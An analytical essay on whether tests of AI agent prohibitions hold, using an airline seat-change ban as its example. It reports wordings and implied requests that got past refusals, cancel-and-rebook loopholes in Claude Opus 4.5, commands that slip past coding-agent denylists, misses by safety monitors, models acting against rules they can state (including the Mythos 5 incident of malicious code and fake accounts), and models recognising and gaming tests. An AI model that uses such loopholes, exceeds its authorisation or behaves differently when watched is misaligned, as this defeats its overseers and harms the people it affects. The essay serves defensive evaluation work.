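*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave still newer agents 110 harmless office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. For example, an agent asked to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance should keep the reason off a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in five attempts on 72.7 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 37.3 per cent. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8 per cent of the tasks but all five times on only 9.1 per cent, so its result varied between runs on 42.7 per cent.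 These tasks are harder than typical office work because the researchers started from requests on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs.

A test can also give different results depending on how the tester reaches the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudoscientific statement. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs at temperature zero and gave a low score in others. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its maker's website, but never through the programming interface.

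A model's overall refusal rate can stay the same while its individual answers change. Other researchers describe refusals as stable, based on refusal rates. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected replies from 13 models twice and found a correlation of 0.975 between the two sets of refusal rates on the shared questions. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that adding randomness hardly changed how often most agents refused. They concluded that an agent's safety response is a stable property of the model, which goes further than their evidence. An agent that gives in to a random tenth of all messages will refuse close to 90 per cent of them in every test, but the tester still won't know which messages it will obey next.

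Some models are consistent from message to message. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini, and its refusal behaviour was the same for nearly all of them. The number of repeats a tester needs therefore depends on the model, and she can find out only by repeating some messages.

### The same request in other words

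*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, including a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five paraphrases of each task. Most agents handled tool errors and changes in date format well. Sensitivity to paraphrases varied a lot between models, with modest improvement in the latest ones.

The study's score for this is the success rate on the paraphrases divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. It can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it completed under the original wording and complete five it failed, the score is still 1. The score also measures whether agents finish permitted work, while a tester of prohibitions needs to know whether any wording leads an agent to take a forbidden action.

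In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) looked for such wordings. They started from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, where the makers describe how their models behave in safety tests. A program extracted 178 candidate statements about self-harm and mental health, violent and other harmful content, and bias. Three researchers identified 56 of them as safety claims.

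Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned things users cannot observe, such as the model's internal workings or a test that outsiders cannot repeat. The researchers then took 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that models should refuse, and decided which claims each request tested. The requests tested 17 of the 29 claims and left 12 untested, even though the benchmark covers the same broad subjects.

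They also had to decide what would count as evidence against each claim. One system card says that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a harmful answer doesn't contradict that claim. The benchmark covered nine of the 11 claims for which refusal was the right standard.

Next, a program reworded the 97 requests with seven operators. These replaced words with near-synonyms, inserted or deleted an adjective or adverb, switched from the first person to the third or from the third to the first, paraphrased the whole request, or swapped one social group for another. For example, they might turn the airline's probe, "Please change my seat to 14C", into "Please switch my seat to 14C" or "Please change his seat to 14C". The program often applied several operators in a row. It discarded variants that were ungrammatical, nearly identical to the original or too far from it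 in meaning, and kept 1,836.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. These results alone would have strongly supported the claims. Three automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. People reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19, which contradicted six of the nine claims.

The models replied to 3,417 variants of requests they had refused in the original wording, and people confirmed a failure in only about one reply in 180. A tester who sent each model one variant of every request would have expected to find about one failure in total. The failures came from 11 of 167 pairs of model and request, and five of the seven operators produced at least one. Someone could cite the low failure rate to defend one test per class, but a single exception refutes a claim of "never", and this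 search found exceptions to most of the claims it could test.

The count of six claims is more fragile than the count of 19 failures. A single reply by Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted four claims about mental health, because one request can test several claims. The same model's six confirmed failures on violent and harmful content contradicted neither of the two claims the benchmark covered in that area. The researchers also agreed only moderately on when a refusal was the right standard.

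Chance could explain some of the changed answers, since the same wording can get different replies. Moshood and colleagues therefore ran every flagged variant four more times, and the classifiers again labelled about 80 per cent of the replies as compliance. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a tester should also rerun the original request, because one refusal doesn't show that the model always refuses it.

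*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an earlier study of older models, found the same combination of a low failure rate and many affected requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94 per cent of altered prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got through. These figures are compatible, because if every variant has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, eight variants will produce at least one failure for 34 per cent of the originals. Failure rates varied by class of request, from above 20 per cent for some kinds of harmful text to zero for working malicious programs. Some classes may therefore be uniform enough for a single test, but the researchers found out which ones only by testing many variants in each.

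### How far to trust an automatic judge

Moshood and colleagues' classifiers flagged 312 failures, about 16 times as many as human reviewers confirmed. The reviewers checked whether the variant still asked for the same harmful thing and, if it did or if that was unclear, whether the model really complied.

| Reviewers' verdict | Variant kept the harmful intent | Model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 88 | 19 |
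| No | 159 | 94 |
| Unclear | 47 | 13 |
| No consensus | 18 | 9 |
| Total reviewed | 312 | 135 |

About half of the flagged variants had lost the original intent. 28 per cent had kept it, compared with 89 per cent in a separate sample of 150 variants. The rates differ because a model is right to answer a request that has become harmless, so searching for changed answers finds the badly made variants. If a paraphrasing program turned "Please change my seat to 14C" into "Please describe seat 14C", the FAQ agent would answer, and a careless test would record a failure.

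The classifiers also mistook many harmless replies for compliance. Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies break a rule and that a judge correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind of reply. It will flag nine of the ten real failures and 99 of the 990 harmless replies, so only one flag in 12 will be real. For comparison, the judge that Li and colleagues used agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 90 per cent of runs.

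Judges also miss failures. Nobody reviewed the replies that the classifiers had labelled as refusals, so the 19 confirmed cases are a minimum.

A judge can give different verdicts on identical replies. Larsen found 154 requests to which one of the small models gave an identical reply five times at temperature zero, and the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. Two judges agreed on 89 per cent of the replies they had both labelled. When Larsen kept only the replies on which they agreed, the share of requests with changing verdicts fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent, so the models' measured instability shrank but did not disappear.

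The choice of judging model can affect a result more than anything else in the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined safety ratings of replies to 36 prompts and traced 43.8 per cent of the variation to which model did the judging. Nearly all the disagreement was over a few borderline replies.

An airline would also need a judge that could apply the airline's own rules. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots against the policies of particular organisations and found that estimated error rates depended on which family of models judged the replies. Even strong annotators found the replies hard to assess when several policies applied at once.

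For the seat rule, the tester can check the booking database instead of relying on a judge. Any seat change counts as a violation, even if the variant lost its original meaning, because the FAQ agent may not change a seat whatever the customer wrote. Meaning does matter when the seat stays the same. If a variant no longer asks for a new seat, the agent has nothing to refuse, and recording a block would make the restriction look better tested than it is. People should therefore read a sample of the blocked variants as well as the ones that seemed to succeed.

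### Requests that leave the aim implied

Indirect wording can change the answer far more often than the small edits in the system-card study did. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that the open model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when the same requests only implied their aim. This was only one model, but Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight agents from 2025, which refused harmful tasks less often as the aim became harder to see.

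Indirect wording can also reduce harmful actions. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), users passed deceptive notices to an assistant and either asked outright for the action in the notice or asked the assistant to handle the notice appropriately. With the second wording, assistants carried out harmful actions 54 per cent as often. They also carried out legitimate actions less often, by a comparable amount, so the indirect wording made them less active in general and no better at telling good requests from bad.

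Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, found the same loss of activity with harmless office tasks. They rewrote requests as hints or observations but kept the names, dates and intended result. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points from 52.7 per cent on one benchmark, and by 10.7 points from 90.7 per cent on another. On the first, the agent left out more of the required actions, while its rate of wrong actions did not change significantly.

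These results are compatible because an agent can misread a hint in two ways. It may miss that the customer wants something done, and so do nothing, or it may understand what the customer wants but not connect it with the rule, and so break the prohibition. How often each happens will differ from one agent to another, so the airline can't use either group of studies to predict what its FAQ agent will do with the message about the daughter in 14B.

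For the same reason, a tester can't compare direct and indirect requests by their failure rates alone. She also has to send both kinds to a copy of the agent without the ban. Suppose the two versions change the seat in these shares of runs:

| Request | Without the ban | With the ban | Seat changes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Hint | 30% | 6% | 80% |

The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the rate with the ban to the rate without it. The ban let through one in five of the seat changes that hints would otherwise have caused, even though the failure rate was only 6 per cent. Most of the apparent blocks happened because the agent did not take the hint.

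An agent may fail to carry out a prohibited request because the task is too hard, just as it may miss a vague hint. Ma and colleagues observed that some agents seemed safer on longer tasks because they couldn't complete them, and the failed attempts counted as refusals. A more capable model might understand the hint or finish the task, so these blocks can disappear when the airline upgrades its agent.

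There is less evidence about requests that a user splits over several messages. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates for single replies with those for agents working through a task in many steps. The rates differed by about six percentage points on average across eight models, rising for four and falling for four. The agents took these steps themselves, and the prompts and tools also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about how models respond to a customer who reveals a request gradually. Some conversations in *TurnFlow* ended with a model giving way as the customer's demands grew, which suggests that a tester should test this kind of conversation separately.

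### An experiment that would settle it for one agent

A tester can find out whether her own agent treats a class alike by varying the wording and repeating each wording. Suppose she collects 20 ways of asking directly for seat 14C, checks that each one really asks for it, and sends each five times. The seat changes in 10 of the 100 conversations. The total doesn't show whether the class is uniform, but the pattern does:

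- If ten wordings each succeed once, the results are consistent with an agent that gives in to every wording about 10 per cent of the time. One wording, repeated often enough, could have revealed this.
- If two wordings succeed all five times and the others never do, the class is mixed. With a uniform rate of 10 per cent, a given wording would succeed five times out of five only once in 100,000.

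Either pattern shows that the prohibition does not hold. After the repair, the first pattern requires testing with more repeats, while the second requires more wordings and narrower classes.

If all 100 conversations end in a block, the tester needs to know how bad the worst of the 20 wordings could still be. Kher and colleagues estimate a separate refusal probability for each prompt and combine the estimates into statements about the worst one. Let θ be the probability that the agent blocks a given wording. If the tester starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely and then sees n blocks in n runs, the probability that θ is above 0.95 is

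1 − 0.95^(n+1)

For one wording, the probability that the block rate is above 0.95 reaches 95 per cent after 58 blocks in a row. If the 20 wordings are independent, the probability that all 20 block rates are above 0.95 is (1 − 0.95^(n+1))²⁰, where n is the number of blocks in a row for each wording. This reaches 95 per cent only when n is 116, which takes 2,320 conversations without a seat change. Her five runs per wording give almost no assurance about the worst one.

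She can save some of this work by next sending the message whose result would reduce the uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this reduced the number of runs Kher and colleagues needed by more than 40 per cent. It helped little with the harmful prompts sent to GPT-4o mini, because nearly all of those prompts produced similar results.

Even 2,320 blocks cover only those 20 wordings. To estimate how often untried wordings fail, the tester needs a new sample of them, ideally from many different people. If the tester sends 59 new wordings once each and all are blocked, the average failure rate for wordings from that source is below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Hints need their own sample, which the tester also needs to send to the copy of the agent that has no ban.

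It also matters which restriction stopped each message. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5. A classifier in front of the model stopped 794 of them, and the model refused 790. If a filter stops the direct requests for seat 14C and the model declines the hints, replacing the model could change the answer to the hints without changing the answer to the direct requests.

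## Does blocking some actions prevent the outcome?

Suppose the FAQ agent refused every wording of "Please change my seat to 14C". It could still move a passenger to 14C by cancelling her booking and making a new one. Most restrictions that developers write apply to actions, such as calls to update_seat, but a prohibition usually concerns an outcome that many different actions can produce.

### Grouping actions by their effect

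Let s be the state of the world before the agent acts, a(s) the state after action a, and F the set of forbidden states. An action can be one tool call or a series of them. Starting from s, two actions a and b are equivalent for the prohibition if both leave the world in a forbidden state:

a(s) ∈ F and b(s) ∈ F

Take a passenger who has seat 22A, and let F contain every state in which she has a different seat.

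| Action | Her seat afterwards | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Change the seat with update_seat | 14C | yes |
| Cancel the booking, then book again in 14C | 14C | yes |
| Cancel the booking | none | no |
| Look up the free seats in row 14 | 22A | no |

The first two actions belong to the same class even though they use different tools and the second may trigger a refund and create a new booking number. Those differences don't matter for a ban on seat changes, but the refund would matter for a ban on refunds, so which actions belong to the same class depends on the prohibition.

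A restriction blocks a set of actions, R. The prohibition holds only if R contains every available action that ends in F. A blocked call to update_seat shows that R contains one of them.

Anthropic observed almost exactly this problem in Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Its system card describes runs on the airline part of τ²-bench, where the policy forbade the agent from modifying basic economy bookings. When customers asked for a different flight, the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In other runs it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed changes, and then changed the flight. Nobody had told it to look for loopholes. Anthropic attributes this to empathy, because the model remarked on customers' distress, for instance after a death in the family. A tester who checked only for modified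 basic economy bookings would have recorded a block, even though the customers got different flights.

The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification. An instruction that names the outcome can therefore cover routes that nobody listed. But a model may still not follow an instruction, and Anthropic does not report how many runs used the new wording.

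Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, gives a general reason to expect such behaviour. If an agent searches for the best way to reach a goal and finds X, banning X doesn't change the goal, so the same search then returns the next-best action. That action may be very similar to X but fall outside the ban. According to the article, this is likely when the agent chooses actions for their consequences, when there are too many similar actions for anyone to describe them all correctly, and when the agent has no complete account of what people value. A commenter below the article largely agrees, but expects sensible developers to avoid designs that need one ban after another.

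### How many routes real denylists miss

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how thoroughly real restrictions block the outcomes they seem to target. They studied denylists for coding agents, which run text commands on a computer. Each rule in a denylist is a text pattern, and the agent's software refuses any command that matches it.

Chen and Lin define an operation by its effect: it is a change in the state of the computer, such as the removal of a file. A command performs an operation if running it produces that change. They then distinguish three cases:

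- A list blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it.
- It fully blocks the operation if it stops every command on that computer that performs it.
- It incompletely blocks the operation if it stops at least one such command and lets at least one other through.

The developer's single probe shows that her restriction blocks a seat change in the first sense, but the prohibition requires the restriction to block seat changes fully.

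Chen and Lin ran each command in an isolated environment to see what it did. For deletion, they checked whether the file was gone. For reading, they put a random marker in a file and checked whether it appeared in the command's output. They ignored warnings and error codes, because a command that displays the file has performed the operation even if it also produces a warning or error. Comparing the text of the commands could not have shown their effects, since two commands with no words in common can do the same thing.

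They applied the check to 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each of seven file operations, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists that blocked the operation did so incompletely. The table shows how many more commands a list would have to block to stop each operation fully.

| Operation | Commands to add, on average | Range |
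|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

One project's list had six rules to keep an agent from reading private settings files, each naming one common command. A tester who tried any of those six commands would have seen a block. But if the list needs the average number of additions, it names fewer than 3 per cent of the commands that can display those files.

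Chen and Lin suggest that authors leave some commands off their lists because they need those commands for other work. Commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. The counts cover all seven operations together, so a command with several uses had more chances to get past a list, which weakens this evidence. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the airline, whose developer can't simply ban the cancellation tool because customers need to cancel bookings.

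Chen and Lin did not ask the people who wrote the lists what they wanted to prevent. They assumed that someone who blocks one way of deleting files wants to block deletion in general, but that person may only have wanted to stop one command that causes a lot of damage by accident. In that case, the list is not incomplete. The number of missing commands also applies to one Debian Linux system with its standard software, and another computer would have a different set of commands.

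The figures are too low in another respect. Chen and Lin confirmed every gap by running the command, but their search may have missed others, and they considered only single commands, not combinations. They also left out network operations, such as sending a file to another computer.

A command missing from a denylist will not necessarily run, because a command that matches no list normally goes to the user for approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of such requests, so this second check may add little protection. Anthropic also keeps a list of rules that are too broad to leave active, and acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found a gap in that list too.

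### Whether new rules catch the remaining routes

A developer who discovers that the FAQ agent can rebook passengers will presumably forbid that too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tested how far rules written after known failures protect against new ones. Their system, SafeAudit, starts from an existing benchmark, a standard set of test cases for agents with a particular set of tools, and works as follows:

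1. A language model turns each benchmark case into a rule that begins with MUST or MUST NOT. The researchers keep a small set of rules that together prevent the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark. They needed between 7 and 20 rules for each environment, meaning a set of tools and data such as an e-mail account.
2. A language model lists chains of tool calls that a user's request might lead to, such as finding a message, finding a contact and sending the message on. For each chain it identifies a step that could go wrong, and then writes requests that would expose the problem. The main experiments used 500 such cases per environment.
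3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one after another and rerun the cases. A case drops out as soon as another model judges the agent's behaviour safe.
4. The cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered. Their share of all generated cases is the uncovered rate.

This procedure counts a case as new only if preventing it takes a rule that the benchmark did not supply. Suppose an agent forwards a tax return to the wrong person because two contacts share a name, and does the same with a medical record. A rule to ask which person the user means would prevent both mistakes, so the second case is not new. For the airline, a rule against restoring a booking with a new seat would cover that route in every language and tone. An upgrade that comes with a new seat would count as new because the rule does not cover it.

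The researchers tested 12 environments from three benchmarks with three models. The table gives the lowest, average and highest uncovered rates in per cent. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 46 | 70 |
| AgentHarm | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| ToolSafety | 6 | 35 | 78 |

The paper's main finding is that existing benchmarks miss more than 20 per cent of unsafe patterns. The average is 31 per cent, but the rate was below 20 per cent in 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model. In one missed case, a user asked an agent to reply to an e-mail about an invoice and use the payment link in it. The agent replied to the right e-mail but took the link from a different, forwarded one.

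The three models in these runs, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all date from 2024. In a smaller experiment that included newer models, GPT-5 had uncovered rates of 7 to 13 per cent in five environments. Rules written for known failures therefore seem to carry over better to new cases when the model is stronger, though some cases still get through.

The uncovered rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in use, and it depends heavily on how the cases were made. The researchers prompted the generating model to discard failures that simple rules would easily block, which raises the rate. They also removed a case after a single safe run, which lowers it. For example, if an agent acts unsafely in 80 per cent of runs on a request, whatever the rules are, that case has only a 7 per cent chance of remaining after 12 rounds (0.8¹²).

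If a case remains, the benchmark may have supplied no rule for it, or the agent may have ignored the rule, since the rules are only instructions in its prompt. GPT-5's low rates could simply mean that it follows instructions better. A weak model can also have a low rate because it fails to carry out the harmful action. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average rate of the three older models, but it completed only 56 to 72 per cent of a set of harmless tasks without any added rules.

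Nobody has a list of every unsafe thing an agent might do, so nobody can calculate ordinary coverage. SafeAudit instead measures one set of cases against another. In two environments, the researchers increased the number of generated cases from 10 to 100, and the uncovered rate rose before levelling off. The generator may have begun to repeat itself, so the plateau isn't evidence that no unsafe routes remain.

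### Judging each action in context

Defenders of action-level restrictions can reply that a system should judge each action when the agent proposes it, instead of relying on a fixed list. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this in its auto mode. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks an action if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. Its instructions are to consider what the action would do, not just the text of the command. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on it and asks the user.

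A check that doesn't rely on a denylist can catch routes that nobody listed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked that attempt. A denylist would have blocked it only if somebody had thought to include the site.

The check also misses some actions. In Anthropic's first evaluation, it allowed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In a later study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers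 rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Auto mode did much better than human review in these conditions, but the result is not enough to support "never", and Anthropic acknowledges that the system "does not eliminate risk".

Such a check also covers only the actions that reach it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents routinely achieved the effect of a dangerous command through a tool the check did not cover.

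### Restricting effects

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records changed files, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of passwords or similar secrets. A language model then compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

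Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way to do the work causes harm. Harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of the tasks with Caper, in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six other systems, and in 19.7 per cent with no check. The system with the highest rate let each command take effect and then showed the agent what had changed so that the agent could undo it, but undoing a command doesn't help once the agent has sent a password to another computer.

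A second experiment shows what observation adds. It paired each of 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

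Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still blocked most of the matching harmless tasks when it relied on predictions. It could tell harmful tasks from harmless ones when it observed the effects.

Caper cannot undo an effect outside its isolated copy, so it has to cut off the network while a command runs. A tool might also behave differently in another run, and an attacker could split one harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Whether an effect counts as acceptable still depends on a language model's output, which can be wrong.

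The airline can avoid that last problem because ordinary software can recognise a forbidden seat. The software could run each proposed change on a copy of the booking database and reject any change that would leave someone with a seat they did not have when the conversation began.

Developers can also restrict effects through the operating system, which applies the same limits to every program an agent starts. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how such limits affect ordinary work. Their strictest policy allowed connections only to listed sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. They applied it to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for coding agents, and it stopped the reference solutions to 39 tasks from working. For 32 of these, the researchers found another solution that the policy allowed. The other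 seven became impossible because the policy forbade something the task itself required.

The policy was not meant to prevent these outcomes, which were legitimate. But even a strict policy against a forbidden outcome may block the usual path and leave another open, as with the coding agents that finished a task despite a read-only file. A restriction prevents an outcome only if every path to it includes at least one step that the restriction blocks. For a changed seat, that step is the write to the booking table.

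The study's strictest policy, which placed broad limits on effects, lowered task completion rates for all 12 agents by 7 to 18 percentage points and raised their average cost per task by 16 to 167 per cent. An airline that restricts writes to one table should lose much less, since the FAQ agent needs few such writes.

### Claiming less

The developer can instead keep her restriction and claim only that the FAQ agent never calls update_seat. That claim remains true even if the agent rebooks a passenger.

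The narrower claim is enough if the act itself causes the harm. Suppose the airline pays a fee for each call to update_seat. Banning the calls then prevents all the fees, even if passengers can get new seats another way. The narrower claim is also the right one for a denylist written only to prevent a particular accident.

A manager who reads that the FAQ agent "cannot change seats" will probably take this to mean the broader claim that passengers will keep their seats. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from Claude Opus 4.5 and advises companies to write precise policies, particularly when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of causing it.

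### A list of paths that somebody can check

To establish that a prohibition prevents an outcome, one would need a finite list of the paths to that outcome, and would have to check that none is missing and that each is closed. Arbital's article gives noughts and crosses as a case where this is possible. If a rule forbids the centre square, one can check the whole board to confirm that no other square serves nearly the same purpose. In most real settings, the possible actions are too varied to check this way.

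The airline's booking system is closer to the board game. For this prohibition, a passenger's booking can be in one of three states: she has her original seat, no seat, or a different seat. The tools move the booking between these states.

| Starting state | Tool | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Original seat | Seat change, upgrade or flight change | New seat |
| Original seat | Cancellation | No seat |
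| No seat | Restoring the booking with the old seat | Original seat |
| No seat | Restoring the booking with another seat | New seat |

If the airline removes the three tools in the first row, cancelling the booking and then restoring it can still lead to a new seat. If the airline also makes the restoring tool reject other seats, no row leads to a new seat, so no series of these calls can produce one.

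This argument fails if the table omits a tool, so the developer should compile the table from the system rather than from memory. The database can list every login with permission to write to the booking table, and she can trace each login to the programs that use it. She then has to run each tool to confirm that her table describes it correctly.

Some outcomes, such as passengers sitting in seats they have not paid for, can happen in more ways than anyone can list. Nobody can list every command available to an agent that can run any program either, although the operating system may still control every way of changing a particular file. Without a complete list of the ways an outcome can happen, the developer can only claim that the agent will not take certain actions, or estimate how often the outcome occurs.

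## Do passed tests predict what the agent does in use?

Suppose the FAQ agent has passed tests of every wording and every route to a changed seat that the tester could find. She wants to tell the airline how the agent will treat real customers, but her tests may not predict this. She may have asked the agent about the rule instead of giving it a task, and it may have behaved better because it detected a test. Customers will send millions of messages, far more than the few thousand she sent. The airline may also replace the model next month.

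### Asking about a rule and giving the agent a task

The easiest way to check a prohibition is to ask the agent, "Are you allowed to rebook this passenger in 14C?" If it answers no, the tester knows that the agent can apply the rule to a question.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how models label a forbidden tool call with whether they prefer to make it. The scenarios concerned code repositories, data and access rights, and in each one the call would work but a stated policy forbade it. In one version, the model labeled the call ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose its next action from several calls, including the forbidden one. The researchers calculated the probability that the model gave each call, adjusted for length, and checked whether it preferred the forbidden one. They did not run any of the calls.

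In 60 scenarios, Qwen3-32B labelled the forbidden call BLOCK but still preferred it in 16, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. A tester who checked only the labels would have given Gemma a perfect score.

The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action, but it had little influence on the choice. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity during labelling, then applied it unchanged to their activity during the choice of action. Given one forbidden and one permitted case, the classifier could tell which was which 76 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But an intervention that pushed the label towards BLOCK had only 1 to 4 per cent as much effect on the preferred action as an intervention designed to change that action.

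Writing "Safety judgment: BLOCK" into the prompt shifted all three models strongly away from the forbidden call. An airline could therefore have a separate check add its verdict to the conversation, but this would only make the forbidden call less likely, not prevent it.

These were medium-sized open models, and the experiment measured their preferences, not executed actions. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, found a similar gap in leading models working on long tasks. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the July 2026 incident that preceded its study. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The incident caused no real-world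 harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A tester who looked at just one of those runs, chosen at random, would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing no such action.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives when it resumes a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, after about four additions, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every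 run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

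The airline's tester should therefore give the agent a task and check the booking database afterwards. If she also asks it about the rule, and it answers correctly but changes the seat anyway, the developer may need to do more than explain the rule better.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

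| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
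| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have clean results on attempted deliveries, but those results may not carry over to real use. GPT-5.5 might attack where the practical obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5's reasons are more reassuring, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its makers intend. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

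It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model does not reveal whether it recognised the test while working. Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

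Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's published figures, in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

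To see how recognition could weaken a clean result, suppose the FAQ agent recognises a share r of the tests and never breaks the rule in those. In the other tests, and in use, it breaks the rule with probability p. The chance that n independent tests are all clean is then

[1 − (1 − r)p]ⁿ

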